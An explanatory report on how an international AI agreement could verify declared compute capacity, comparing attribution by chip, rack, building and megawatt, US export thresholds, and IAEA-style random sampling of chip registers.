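# Checking declared compute capacity for AI training without counting every chip

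## What a declaration of compute capacity states, and how it can be false

A declaration of compute capacity is a state's or company's report of how much computing power it has for artificial intelligence (AI), what hardware provides it and where that hardware is. Many proposals for an international limit on AI training start from such reports. The largest AI models need enormous amounts of calculation on specialised chips, which, unlike data and software, occupy buildings and draw electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their computing capability among the things that one party could verify about another. It adds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight. Any such scheme therefore involves a declaring party, which makes the report,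 and a verifier, the state or international body that checks it.

No agreement of this kind was in force as of September 2026. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals but no existing treaty, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still treats international AI agreements as something for the future.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in treaty language what a declaration would contain. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It would give each state 120 days to submit a register with the location, type and quantity of its AI chips, their serial numbers where these exist, and the network connections between them. The state would then update the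 register at least every 90 days and announce any planned move of chips at least 14 days ahead. Declared capacity can be calculated from the register by multiplying the number of chips of each type by the speed of that type and adding up the results.

### Chips, racks, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the computation in training or running a neural network. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which is rated at 989 trillion (roughly 10¹⁵) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An "H100-equivalent" is the capacity of one H100 at a stated number format. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, or around $30,000 each.

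Developers of large models use many chips together. Manufacturers mount several in a server (eight is common for the H100) and stack servers in racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 newer chips in one rack and links them so tightly that they work almost as one machine. A cluster is a larger set of chips on a shared network, and a data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two. The distinction matters because a party can declare a building and one cluster in it while leaving out a second cluster in the same building.

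An agreement must set a threshold above which compute has to be declared. Scher and colleagues set it at more than 16 H100-equivalents located close together or on a common network. Two eight-chip H100 servers in a building would not have to be declared, but three would, as would a single NVL72 rack. The agreement must also say which types of chip it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators, leaving out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, though they note that it is still unsettled whether those could also be used to violate an agreement.

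### Capacity, training compute and use

Capacity is a speed, in operations per second. Training compute is a total: all the operations that go into producing one model. The two are easy to confuse because the literature abbreviates the first as FLOP/s and the second as FLOP. One identity connects them:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips reach in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

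A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, has a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% utilisation it sustains 4 × 10¹⁹, and over a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) it performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips at the same utilisation would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in that time. An agreement therefore has to state how it counts operations. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

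A declaration of capacity covers only the first two factors of the identity. The other two, utilisation and time, depend on how the owner uses the chips. The same 100,000 H100s contribute nothing to training while they are idle or being used to answer users' questions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. A state could carry out an unauthorised training run in a data centre that it had declared accurately.

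The same identity can be used to calculate how many chips it would take to break a limit on training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The example cluster would pass that limit in about seven hours, and about 320 H100s at the same utilisation would pass it in 90 days. With 16 H100s, the run would take two years, even on more favourable assumptions (8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation), which is part of the reason for setting the threshold for undeclared clusters at that size. How accurate a declaration must be therefore depends on the training limit it supports. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a discrepancy of 320 chips, or 0.3% of the example cluster, would be enough for a prohibited run.

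A declared total can also be wrong when one company owns the chips and another uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The total would count the same chips twice if both owner and tenant declared them, and omit them if each left them to the other. Baker and colleagues propose that organisations declare what they own separately from what they use. They consider ownership less sensitive, since a list of data centres would give a rival much less than model weights and training code would.

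Outside estimates are too imprecise to replace such lists. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.6 million H100-equivalents of capacity in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. That interval is 1.5 million wide, fifteen times the size of the example cluster.

### Four ways for a declaration to be false

Baker and colleagues divide verification into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. A verifier has to establish that what the party declared is true and that the party left nothing out. They split undeclared uses into hidden uses of declared clusters, undeclared clusters inside known data centres, and standalone undeclared clusters. The first concerns activity, while the other two concern capacity. A declaration of capacity can also be false because listed chips are missing or because the party has rated its chips too low.

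Suppose that a party declares 100,000 H100-equivalents, in the form of 100,000 chips at one site.

| What is wrong | What is really there | Capacity missing from the declared total |
|---|---|---|
| Listed chips are absent | 95,000 chips at the site | None, if the other 5,000 still exist; but their location is unknown |
| Chips at a declared site are unlisted | 105,000 chips at the site | 5,000 H100-equivalents |
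| A whole site is undeclared | 100,000 chips at the site and 5,000 in another building | 5,000 H100-equivalents |
| Units are rated too low | 100,000 chips at the site, each 2.3 times as fast as the party reports | 130,000 H100-equivalents |

Under a cap, the dangerous error is understatement. A party that overstates its capacity uses up its own allowance and gains nothing directly, unless the agreement sets later limits as a percentage of the first declaration, in which case an inflated starting figure would leave room to grow. A verifier might therefore be too quick to dismiss missing chips when, for example, the party listed 100,000, the inspectors found 95,000, and the total is safely under the cap.

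If 5,000 chips are missing from a declared hall, they may be running in a building that no inspector visits, since chips that cost $30,000 each are seldom simply lost. At 40% utilisation they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days. The declared total would still be correct, because the party does own 100,000 chips. The missing chips and the undeclared site would then be a single violation, and the shortfall in the declared hall may be the only sign of it that inspectors can observe.

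Chips can also be missing from the list for innocent reasons, since chips fail and operators scrap them. A dishonest party would give the same explanation, so Scher and colleagues count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. The rule is harsh on operators who store old chips carelessly, but without it a party could explain any gap in the list by claiming to have thrown the chips away.

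Under-rating chips can make the declared total far too low even when every chip is present, listed and correctly counted. The factor of 2.3 in the table comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which compares Google's TPUv7 with the H100 on peak 8-bit operations. A party that entered 100,000 TPUv7s as if they were H100s would hide more capacity than it declared. A party can also reach a low figure without lying, since chips have several properties and the parties may disagree about which one to measure. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity of the world's AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year when measured by their ability to run AI agents, but 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations. Unless the agreement fixes the measure in advance, a party can choose the one that gives it the lower total.

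Nuclear inspectors were worst at detecting whole undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how one system for verifying that states were not acquiring nuclear weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Other means exposed these programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon, and governments later strengthened the system. Still, inspectors could do sound work at declared sites and reach the wrong conclusion about the country.

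A hidden site for AI chips can be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that an agreement would bring big clusters under monitoring, while violators might keep small secret data centres. Clusters too small to require declaration also raise a problem. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that progress in distributed training may let a developer combine many small clusters for one large run, including clusters that an agreement had exempted as harmless.

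A party that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these routes the verifier watches least. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it at the scheme's weakest point. They concede that this is only a rule of thumb, since a party could also combine several small violations, such as a thousand unlisted chips in a declared hall and another thousand in a warehouse, each too few to matter alone. To allow for this, they propose setting the threshold for each kind of violation lower than the total amount the agreement is meant to catch, for example at half.

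### Why inspectors cannot count chips as they counted missiles

Nuclear arms control is the obvious model. According to Baker, under the stronger treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, each side reported the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other checked the reports with satellites and on-site inspections. But there were far fewer weapons to count than there are AI chips. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and its successor New START set lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of about 20.2 million for the world's stock of frontier AI chips, which is about 3,400 chips for every warhead that START I allowed one side.

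Inspection looks less daunting when measured in sites rather than chips, because large buildings hold thousands of chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors over 700 declared facilities. The difficult part is checking the chips inside each building. An inspector who spent one minute on each chip in a 100,000-chip cluster would need about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour working days.

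By then the list would be out of date. A server with eight H100s fits in a van and works wherever there is power and cooling, whereas a long-range missile needs a launcher and a bomber needs an airfield. The list also goes out of date when a party honestly adds chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a party's own stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li gives for the world's 8-bit capacity, its capacity would grow by about a quarter in the 90 days between two updates of the register. If an inspector found an unlisted rack late in that period, it might belong to a concealed cluster or have been delivered the week before.

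AI chips are also difficult to verify because they have many uses. A missile of a banned type is a violation wherever it is found, but an AI chip is an ordinary commercial product that can train a new model one month and run a finished one for customers the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. Nuclear material is a closer parallel than missiles in this respect, because states hold it lawfully for power generation. They declare how much they have and where, and IAEA inspectors check those accounts by measurement and surveillance. The evidence against a state is a quantity that does not match its account, rather than the presence of the material.

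## Attributing capacity to a chip, a rack, a building or a megawatt

Treaties that limit nuclear warheads face a similar difficulty. During the Cold War, satellites could count silos and submarine launch tubes but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. American and Soviet negotiators worked around this with attribution rules, which give every unit of a type the same agreed value, whatever the individual unit does. A similar rule for compute would let a verifier multiply the number of chips, racks, buildings or megawatts by a fixed figure instead of measuring how fast each machine runs.

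### How START I and New START counted warheads

Article III of START I gave each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18 and three for the American Minuteman III, and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that many. Inspectors therefore needed the number of missiles of each type rather than a count of every warhead in the Soviet force. Up to ten times a year, they could also look at the front end of a missile to confirm that it held no more than its attributed number. A missile was allowed to carry fewer, so nobody had to measure the difference.

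The treaty was more lenient with bombers. A heavy bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. An American bomber with such missiles generally counted as ten warheads although it could carry up to twenty, and a Soviet one as eight although it could carry up to sixteen. A force that counted as 6,000 warheads under the treaty could therefore have a good deal more. The usual justification was that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets, so a treaty should encourage both sides to rely on them.

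New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, changed the rule for missiles by counting the warheads actually on each deployed one. This made the missile total more accurate, but each deployed heavy bomber still counted as one warhead, even though a B-52 can carry twenty cruise missiles. The new rule also required more work from both sides. Before an inspection, the host had to state how many warheads were on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads. The rule also left a gap, because a missile that carries one warhead but has room for three can take two more after the inspectors leave. START I would normally have counted that missile as three all along.

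Neither rule produced a true count of warheads, but Baker found no known major failure of verification under either treaty. There were, however, few known attempts to cheat. A coarse count can evidently be good enough if both sides accept its errors beforehand. The earlier SALT I agreement, from 1972, shows the danger of choosing the wrong unit. It limited missile launchers but not warheads. Both sides kept fitting missiles with several warheads each, so the number of warheads grew while the number of launchers did not. An agreement that limited racks or megawatts would give its parties the same reason to get more computing out of each one.

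### Rating a chip by its model

The chip model is the finest of the four levels. The agreement would contain a table with one value for each model, and declared capacity would be the sum of each model's chip count times its value. US export rules already contain a suitable measure, total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines it as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. The rate is doubled because each multiply-accumulate consists of a multiplication and an addition.

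For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers, the calculation runs as follows:

- The chip performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.
- Each one is two operations, which makes 1,979 trillion operations per second.
- Multiplied by a bit length of 8, this gives a TPP of 15,832.

The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is twice as great, so the result is again 15,832. Without this weighting, a party could halve its declared capacity by quoting the 16-bit speed instead of the 8-bit one. Nvidia's data sheets also list speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. The US definition ignores these speeds, and using them by mistake would give 31,664.

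One H100-equivalent is 15,832 TPP. National Law Review gives rough figures of 36,000 TPP for Nvidia's newer B200, or about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and 54,000 TPP for the B300, or about 3.4.

An inspector who applies this rule has to establish which model a chip is, not how fast it is running. A party could cheat by relabelling fast chips as slow ones, or by loading firmware that makes a fast chip identify itself as a slower model and run at the lower speed while inspectors are present. Laboratory tests on a few chips would help against crude relabelling. They have a recent precedent in a US rule on certain chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026), which requires a qualified third-party laboratory to confirm the technical specifications of every shipment before it leaves the United States. Firmware limits are harder to deal with because the owner may be able to remove them later. The safer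 rule would rate the chip by what its hardware can do, much as START I counted a half-loaded missile as a full one.

The chip rule mostly overstates capacity. It uses peak speed, which chips never sustain in real work, and counts a faulty chip the same as a working one. It can also understate capacity, because it ignores memory. National Law Review lists the H100 and the H200 together at 15,832 TPP because they do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has considerably more memory and faster access to it. For work that depends on memory, such as running large models for users, a party with H200s has more useful capacity than it declares.

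### One hall under four rules

Suppose a party declares a hall with 1,000 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each with 72 chips that National Law Review treats as B200s. The building has room for 1,200 racks and can supply them with 140 megawatts, and each rack draws roughly 120 to 140 kilowatts. Under the chip rule, the hall's 72,000 chips count for 36,000 TPP each, for a total of 2.592 billion TPP, or about 163,700 H100-equivalents.

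The table compares this figure with the totals under three coarser rules. It then repeats the calculation for a hall where the party has removed half the chips, and for one where it has replaced every rack with the newer GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 B300s. The building rule, included as an illustration, assumes that every rack position holds a GB300, the fastest rack on the agreement's list.

| What the verifier counts | Value of each unit | H100-equivalents in the original hall | With half the chips removed | With GB300 racks |
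|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, by model | 36,000 TPP (B200) or 54,000 TPP (B300) | 163,700 | 81,900 | 245,600 |
| Racks, by model | 2,592,000 TPP (GB200) or 3,888,000 TPP (GB300) | 163,700 | 163,700 | 245,600 |
| Building | 1,200 GB300 racks | 294,700 | 294,700 | 294,700 |
| Megawatts | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

With a rack rule, inspectors count 1,000 racks instead of 72,000 chips. At one minute each, that takes about 17 hours instead of 1,200. They have to establish the number and model of the racks but don't have to check the contents, provided that no rack can hold more capacity than the rule attributes to it. That condition is the main weakness, because a party could put faster chips into an old frame or build a rack of its own design that isn't in any table. Where racks are only partly full, the rule overstates the party's capacity, to the party's disadvantage.

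A building rule requires the least work from inspectors once they are at the site. They confirm that the building exists, measure how many racks it could hold and check where it ends, since an annex or a second floor would add capacity. In the example, the rule overstates the hall's capacity by 80%. It also overstates what the building could run, because 1,200 GB300 racks at 140 kilowatts each would need 168 megawatts and only 140 are available. Under this rule, the hall alone would use up nearly all of a party's cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents. The party would understandably ask for a more exact rule, which would require letting inspectors in to count racks or chips.

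The negotiators could instead give each building an average value, but this would reward any party whose buildings are denser than average. A value of 160,000 H100-equivalents would be about right for the original hall, but refitting it with GB300 racks would add more than 80,000 that the declaration would not include. A high value would protect the verifier but be less fair to an honest party than a typical one, so no single value can serve both while buildings differ so much.

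For the megawatt rule, the table uses a conversion from Koopmanschap and Barten, who equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and the rest powers the server around it, the network and the cooling. An inspector has to establish how much power the site can deliver, either from its transformers, generators and cooling plant or by metering what it draws. The agreement must also specify the point at which power is counted. If cooling and losses add 20% to the load of the racks, the same hall has 140 megawatts at the racks and 168 at the grid connection, a difference of 28,000 H100-equivalents at the same conversion rate.

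*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) regards power as a coarse proxy for computing activity, because climate simulations and financial models also use large amounts of it. A rule that attributed AI capacity by the megawatt would overstate the capacity of a data centre full of ordinary processors and understate that of one full of the newest AI chips. The simplest way to exploit such a rule would be to buy the most efficient chips on the market, which is legal.

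### What counts as one GB200

The chip rule works only if both sides mean the same thing by "chip", and manufacturers' product names can be ambiguous. Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module with one ordinary processor and two graphics processing units (GPUs), the parts that do the AI calculations. An NVL72 rack has 36 of these modules and therefore 72 GPUs. If a party correctly lists 36,000 GB200s for the hall in the example, a verifier who counts each one as a single GPU will calculate 81,900 H100-equivalents, half the true figure.

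The GPU count is also ambiguous, because each of these GPUs consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. In 2025 Nvidia announced a future rack as the NVL144, counting the pieces of silicon, and later called the same design NVL72, counting the packages. A register that copied Nvidia's product names could have been wrong by a factor of two for that rack as well.

There is also a smaller discrepancy in speed. Nvidia rates the GPU in a GB200 module at about 5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, compared with 4.5 quadrillion for a B200 sold on its own. The higher speed gives a TPP of 40,000 instead of 36,000. For the hall, this would mean about 181,900 H100-equivalents instead of 163,700, a difference of 18,200 due only to which line of the data sheet is used. A usable table would have to give a part number, a physical description and a value for each unit, so that nobody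 had to interpret a name. It would also need a default value for unlisted models. Setting this to the highest value in the table until a model has been tested would encourage parties to submit new chips promptly.

### Half-empty racks, mixed halls and spares

Operators fill halls in stages, so half-empty racks will be common. The rack rule counts them as full, which in the example gives twice the true capacity. One compromise would be to count trays, so that an NVL72 rack with nine of its 18 four-GPU trays would count as half. An inspector can count the trays from the front without opening anything. But this brings back the gap in New START, because the party can slide nine more trays into each half-full rack the week after the inspection, adding up to 81,900 H100-equivalents to the hall. The full-rack rule would already have counted those trays. The better choice depends on how often inspectors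 return and on whether the party must announce deliveries, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require for planned movements of chips.

In a mixed hall, the difficulty is telling the chip generations apart. Suppose half of the 1,000 racks are GB200 and half are GB300, for a total of about 204,600 H100-equivalents. If the party declares them all as GB200, it hides about 40,900 of these. Counting racks or chips would not reveal this, because every rack is present and has 72 GPUs. Inspectors have to either check the model of at least some units or count every rack as GB300 unless the party shows which ones are GB200.

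Sp
are chips are hard to attribute because they stand in no rack and draw no power, so neither the rack rule nor a reading of the electricity meter counts them. If the operator keeps 2% of its chips in a storeroom for repairs, that is 1,440 B200s, or about 3,300 H100-equivalents. This is about ten times the 320 H100s that could pass a training limit of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. New START dealt with a similar problem by setting two limits, 700 for deployed missiles and bombers and 800 for all launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. An agreement on compute could likewise list spares separately in the declaration and count them at full value, which would at least entitle inspectors to visit the storeroom.

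### New number formats and outdated ratios

The values in the table will also become outdated. The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's, entirely because of faster 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates the two chips at the same speed on 8-bit numbers. TPP takes the highest result for any format, so refitting the hall with B300s raises its capacity from 163,700 to 245,600 H100-equivalents. Under an agreement that compared chips by their 8-bit speed, its capacity would not change. Either figure might be right for a particular purpose. Developers have used very short numbers mainly to run finished models, but if they learn to train large models that way too, the higher figure will be the relevant one. A cautious verifier would use the highest result across all formats, although this counts speed that a party may be unable to use in training.

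Ageing is a more serious problem for the megawatt rule. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, delivers 2,000 TPP for 300 watts, or about 7 TPP per watt. The H100 delivers about 23 per watt and the B200, at 1,000 watts, about 36. A conversion based on H100s therefore overstates the capacity of a site with old chips and understates that of a site with new ones. The rule assigns the hall in the example 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, but the hall has about 1,170 and would have about 1,750 after the refit. A party under a cap in megawatts could raise its capacity to 75% above the assumed level without declaring anything more.

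Even if the parties revised the ratio every year, the right ratio for a site would depend on which chips it holds, and a verifier who knew that would get a better answer from the chip rule. The parties could instead apply the ratio for the most efficient chip on sale to every site. At 1,750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the rule would no longer understate the refitted hall's capacity, but it would credit an operator of H100s with about 75% more capacity than it has. The megawatt rule is therefore more useful as an upper limit than as a measurement. An operator has declared too many chips if the site's power supply could not run them, and a supply far larger than the chips need calls for an explanation.

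### Which chips a declaration should cover

None of these rules determines which chips parties must declare. These "covered chips" are hard to define, as the US experience shows, because chip makers have repeatedly designed products to fall outside the definition.

The first US controls, in October 2022, covered fast chips only if they could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which did the same AI arithmetic but had slower links. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that a year after the first controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, replaced the link-speed criterion with performance density. This is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, and limiting it makes it harder to assemble the same capacity from many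 small chips. BIS also created a "gray zone" for chips that stay below the threshold but defeat its purpose, and sellers must notify BIS before selling them.

The 2023 rule set its main threshold for data-centre chips at a TPP of 4,800. The values below, calculated from Nvidia's rated speeds, show how such a threshold would affect a declaration.

| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| V100, data-centre chip from 2017 | 2,000 | 0.13 |
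| H20, made for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| A100, data-centre chip from 2020 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| RTX 4090, consumer graphics card from 2022 | 5,285 | 0.33 |
| H100, data-centre chip from 2022 | 15,832 | 1 |

A threshold of 4,800 TPP just covers the A100 but not the V100 or H20. A party with 100,000 H20s would hold about 15,000 H100-equivalents without having to declare them. The H20 also has faster memory than the H100, so it runs models better than its TPP suggests. Old chips are less of a concern because matching one H100 takes eight V100s, which together draw more than three times as much power, although a state that already owned them might accept the higher electricity bill.

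Lowering the performance threshold for chips brings in more capacity but also many more chips. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a higher TPP than the A100. If a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents on a common network applied to every kind of chip, an internet café with 50 of these cards would have to file a declaration. The cards have little memory and no fast links to one another, so TPP exaggerates how useful they are for training a large model. One solution would be to count them at a discount, as START I did with bombers. Another would be to cover consumer cards only when they are installed in large numbers in a data centre, where they would substitute for AI chips.

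Koopmanschap and Barten leave out older and general-purpose chips partly because these lack built-in security features that some monitoring methods depend on. This exclusion is convenient, but it doesn't show that the chips are harmless. An agreement could leave them out at first but still require parties to report large purchases of them, so that others would notice if a party moved its training to uncovered hardware.

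A definition also needs a rule for doubtful cases. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced extra checks for companies that make chips to other firms' designs. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), US rules presume that an advanced logic chip is a covered data-centre chip, and manufacturers can overcome this presumption only in certain ways, which BIS narrowed further in November 2026. The burden of proof is on the company that knows the design. An international agreement could adopt the same presumption, so that a verifier would not have to prove what an unfamiliar chip can do before asking for a declaration.

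### Adding up capacity under US export rules

US regulators have also set thresholds for whole clusters, customers and countries. A 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had network links above 100 gigabits per second. The order did not specify a bit length, and reaching the threshold would have taken about 101,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers but half as many on 8-bit numbers. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively feasible, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company had reason to deceive. A later order revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

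The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in the same month, came closer to a national cap. It set a default allocation of 790 million TPP for most countries outside the groups of close allies and arms-embargoed countries, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 49,900 H100s, or 304 GB200 NVL72 racks. Countries that gave satisfactory security commitments could receive up to twice as much. The allocation was never tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has now formally rescinded it.

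The rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) explained that it was meant to stop customers from getting round export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster and National Law Review, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' TPP.

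BIS did not translate the threshold of 12 million into hardware, but National Law Review estimated that it would take 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s to exceed it. Four GB200 NVL72 racks total about 10.4 million, and a fifth takes the total over the threshold. The hall of 1,000 racks has 216 times the threshold. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 758 H100s need less than one megawatt, whereas BIS guidance of May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

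The threshold would still be too high for a strict limit on training. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. BIS chose the figure to restrict how much capacity particular customers can rent, so the rule counts only the capacity that a data centre provides to them. A declaration for an international agreement would need to state both this capacity and the data centre's total, since the same hall could serve several states' companies in turn.

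Operators cannot stay below the rule's threshold simply by dividing chips among several buildings, because the rule covers linked data centres as well as single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, including over digital links. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves the affected customers from the rest. Whether two sites are linked therefore depends on network configuration, which an operator can change much faster than it can move racks. An international agreement could avoid the question by adding up everything that one party owns, wherever it is, but this would require tracing ownership through subsidiaries and tenants.

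To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, the exporter has to obtain information from the data centre about how it screens its customers. If the data centre refuses, that counts as a warning sign, and the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before it ships. This gives data centres a reason to answer, but the answers may still be false. Anyone can calculate a customer's capacity by multiplying the public TPP of each chip model by the number of those chips working for the customer, but that number comes from the data centre's own records.

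## Random sampling of listed chips

Inspectors can test such records by picking entries at random from the declared list and asking to see those chips. In this list-to-floor check, the operator takes the inspectors to the position listed for each selected entry, and they compare the serial number on the chip with the one on the list. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that AI chips often have a serial number burned in, which inspectors can read both physically and through software. The check detects listed chips that are missing, but not chips that the party left off the list, because no entry leads to them.

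### The chance of finding a missing chip

Suppose that a list has N entries, that D of the listed chips are missing and that the inspectors check n entries. The first chip they ask for is present with probability (N − D)/N. If it is there, the next is present with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), because they don't pick the same entry twice. Multiplying n such fractions gives the chance that they find nothing wrong. The detection probability p, the chance of finding at least one missing chip, is the remainder:

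p = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the exact, or hypergeometric, form. It is awkward to solve for n, so inspectors use approximations. The simplest assumes that the share of missing chips stays at D/N throughout, as if the inspectors put each entry back before drawing the next:

n ≈ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − D/N)

Another approximation starts from the missing chips. Each has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so all D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. If β is the accepted risk of finding nothing, or 1 − p, then:

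n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

The IAEA uses this formula and rounds the result up. Both approximations give too many checks, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the IAEA's is never more than three items too high in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. The simpler formula gives far too many checks when very few chips are missing. For a 90% chance of finding a single missing chip among 100,000, it gives about 230,000 checks, more than twice the number of chips. The correct number is 90,000, because the inspectors find the chip only if it is among those they check.

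The table gives the exact number of checks needed for a 90% chance of detection, for a stock of 100,000 chips and for one of 20 million, which is roughly the world's stock.

| Share missing | Missing from 100,000 | Checks | Missing from 20 million | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 22 | 2,000,000 | 22 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 229 | 200,000 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,276 | 20,000 | 2,302 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90,000 | 200 | about 228,900 |

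In the first three rows, the second stock is 200 times as large as the first, but the number of checks hardly changes because it depends mainly on the missing share, D/N. When this share is small and the sample is a small part of the stock, a 90% chance of detection requires about 2.3 × N/D checks. At one minute each, 230 checks take less than four hours, while examining all 100,000 chips would take 208 working days.

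Random sampling stays practical for large stocks only if the number of missing chips that matters grows with the stock. If inspectors must be able to detect 1,000 missing chips regardless of the stock's size, they need 229 checks in a stock of 100,000 but about 46,000 in a stock of 20 million. The number of checks therefore depends on how many missing chips an agreement can tolerate.

### The significant number

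According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the model text for nuclear inspection agreements left its key terms undefined, and a group of technical experts worked on them for several years before proposing figures in 1977. They sought numbers for four quantities: the amount of material that matters, the time available to detect its loss, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm. An agreement on compute would need numbers for the same four quantities.

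The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. To find D, inspectors divide the amount they want to detect by the average amount in each item and round up. If each container held 2 kg of plutonium, D would be four containers.

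In a statistical manual for its inspectors, the IAEA (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of low-enriched uranium. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg, the contents of 75 items, inspectors have to check 470 items, or about 4% of the total.

For chips, the equivalent of the significant quantity is the significant number, the smallest number of missing or hidden chips that would permit a serious violation. It follows from the earlier identity for training compute, solved for the number of chips:

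significant number = training limit / (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

The earlier figure of about 320 chips is the number of H100s needed to reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in a 90-day run at 40% utilisation. The next table applies the IAEA formula to this limit and two higher ones, again for a 90% chance of detection.

| Training limit (operations) | Significant number of H100s | Checks in a stock of 100,000 | Checks in a stock of 20 million |
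|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 717 | 143,400 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 72 | 14,400 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 8 | 1,440 |

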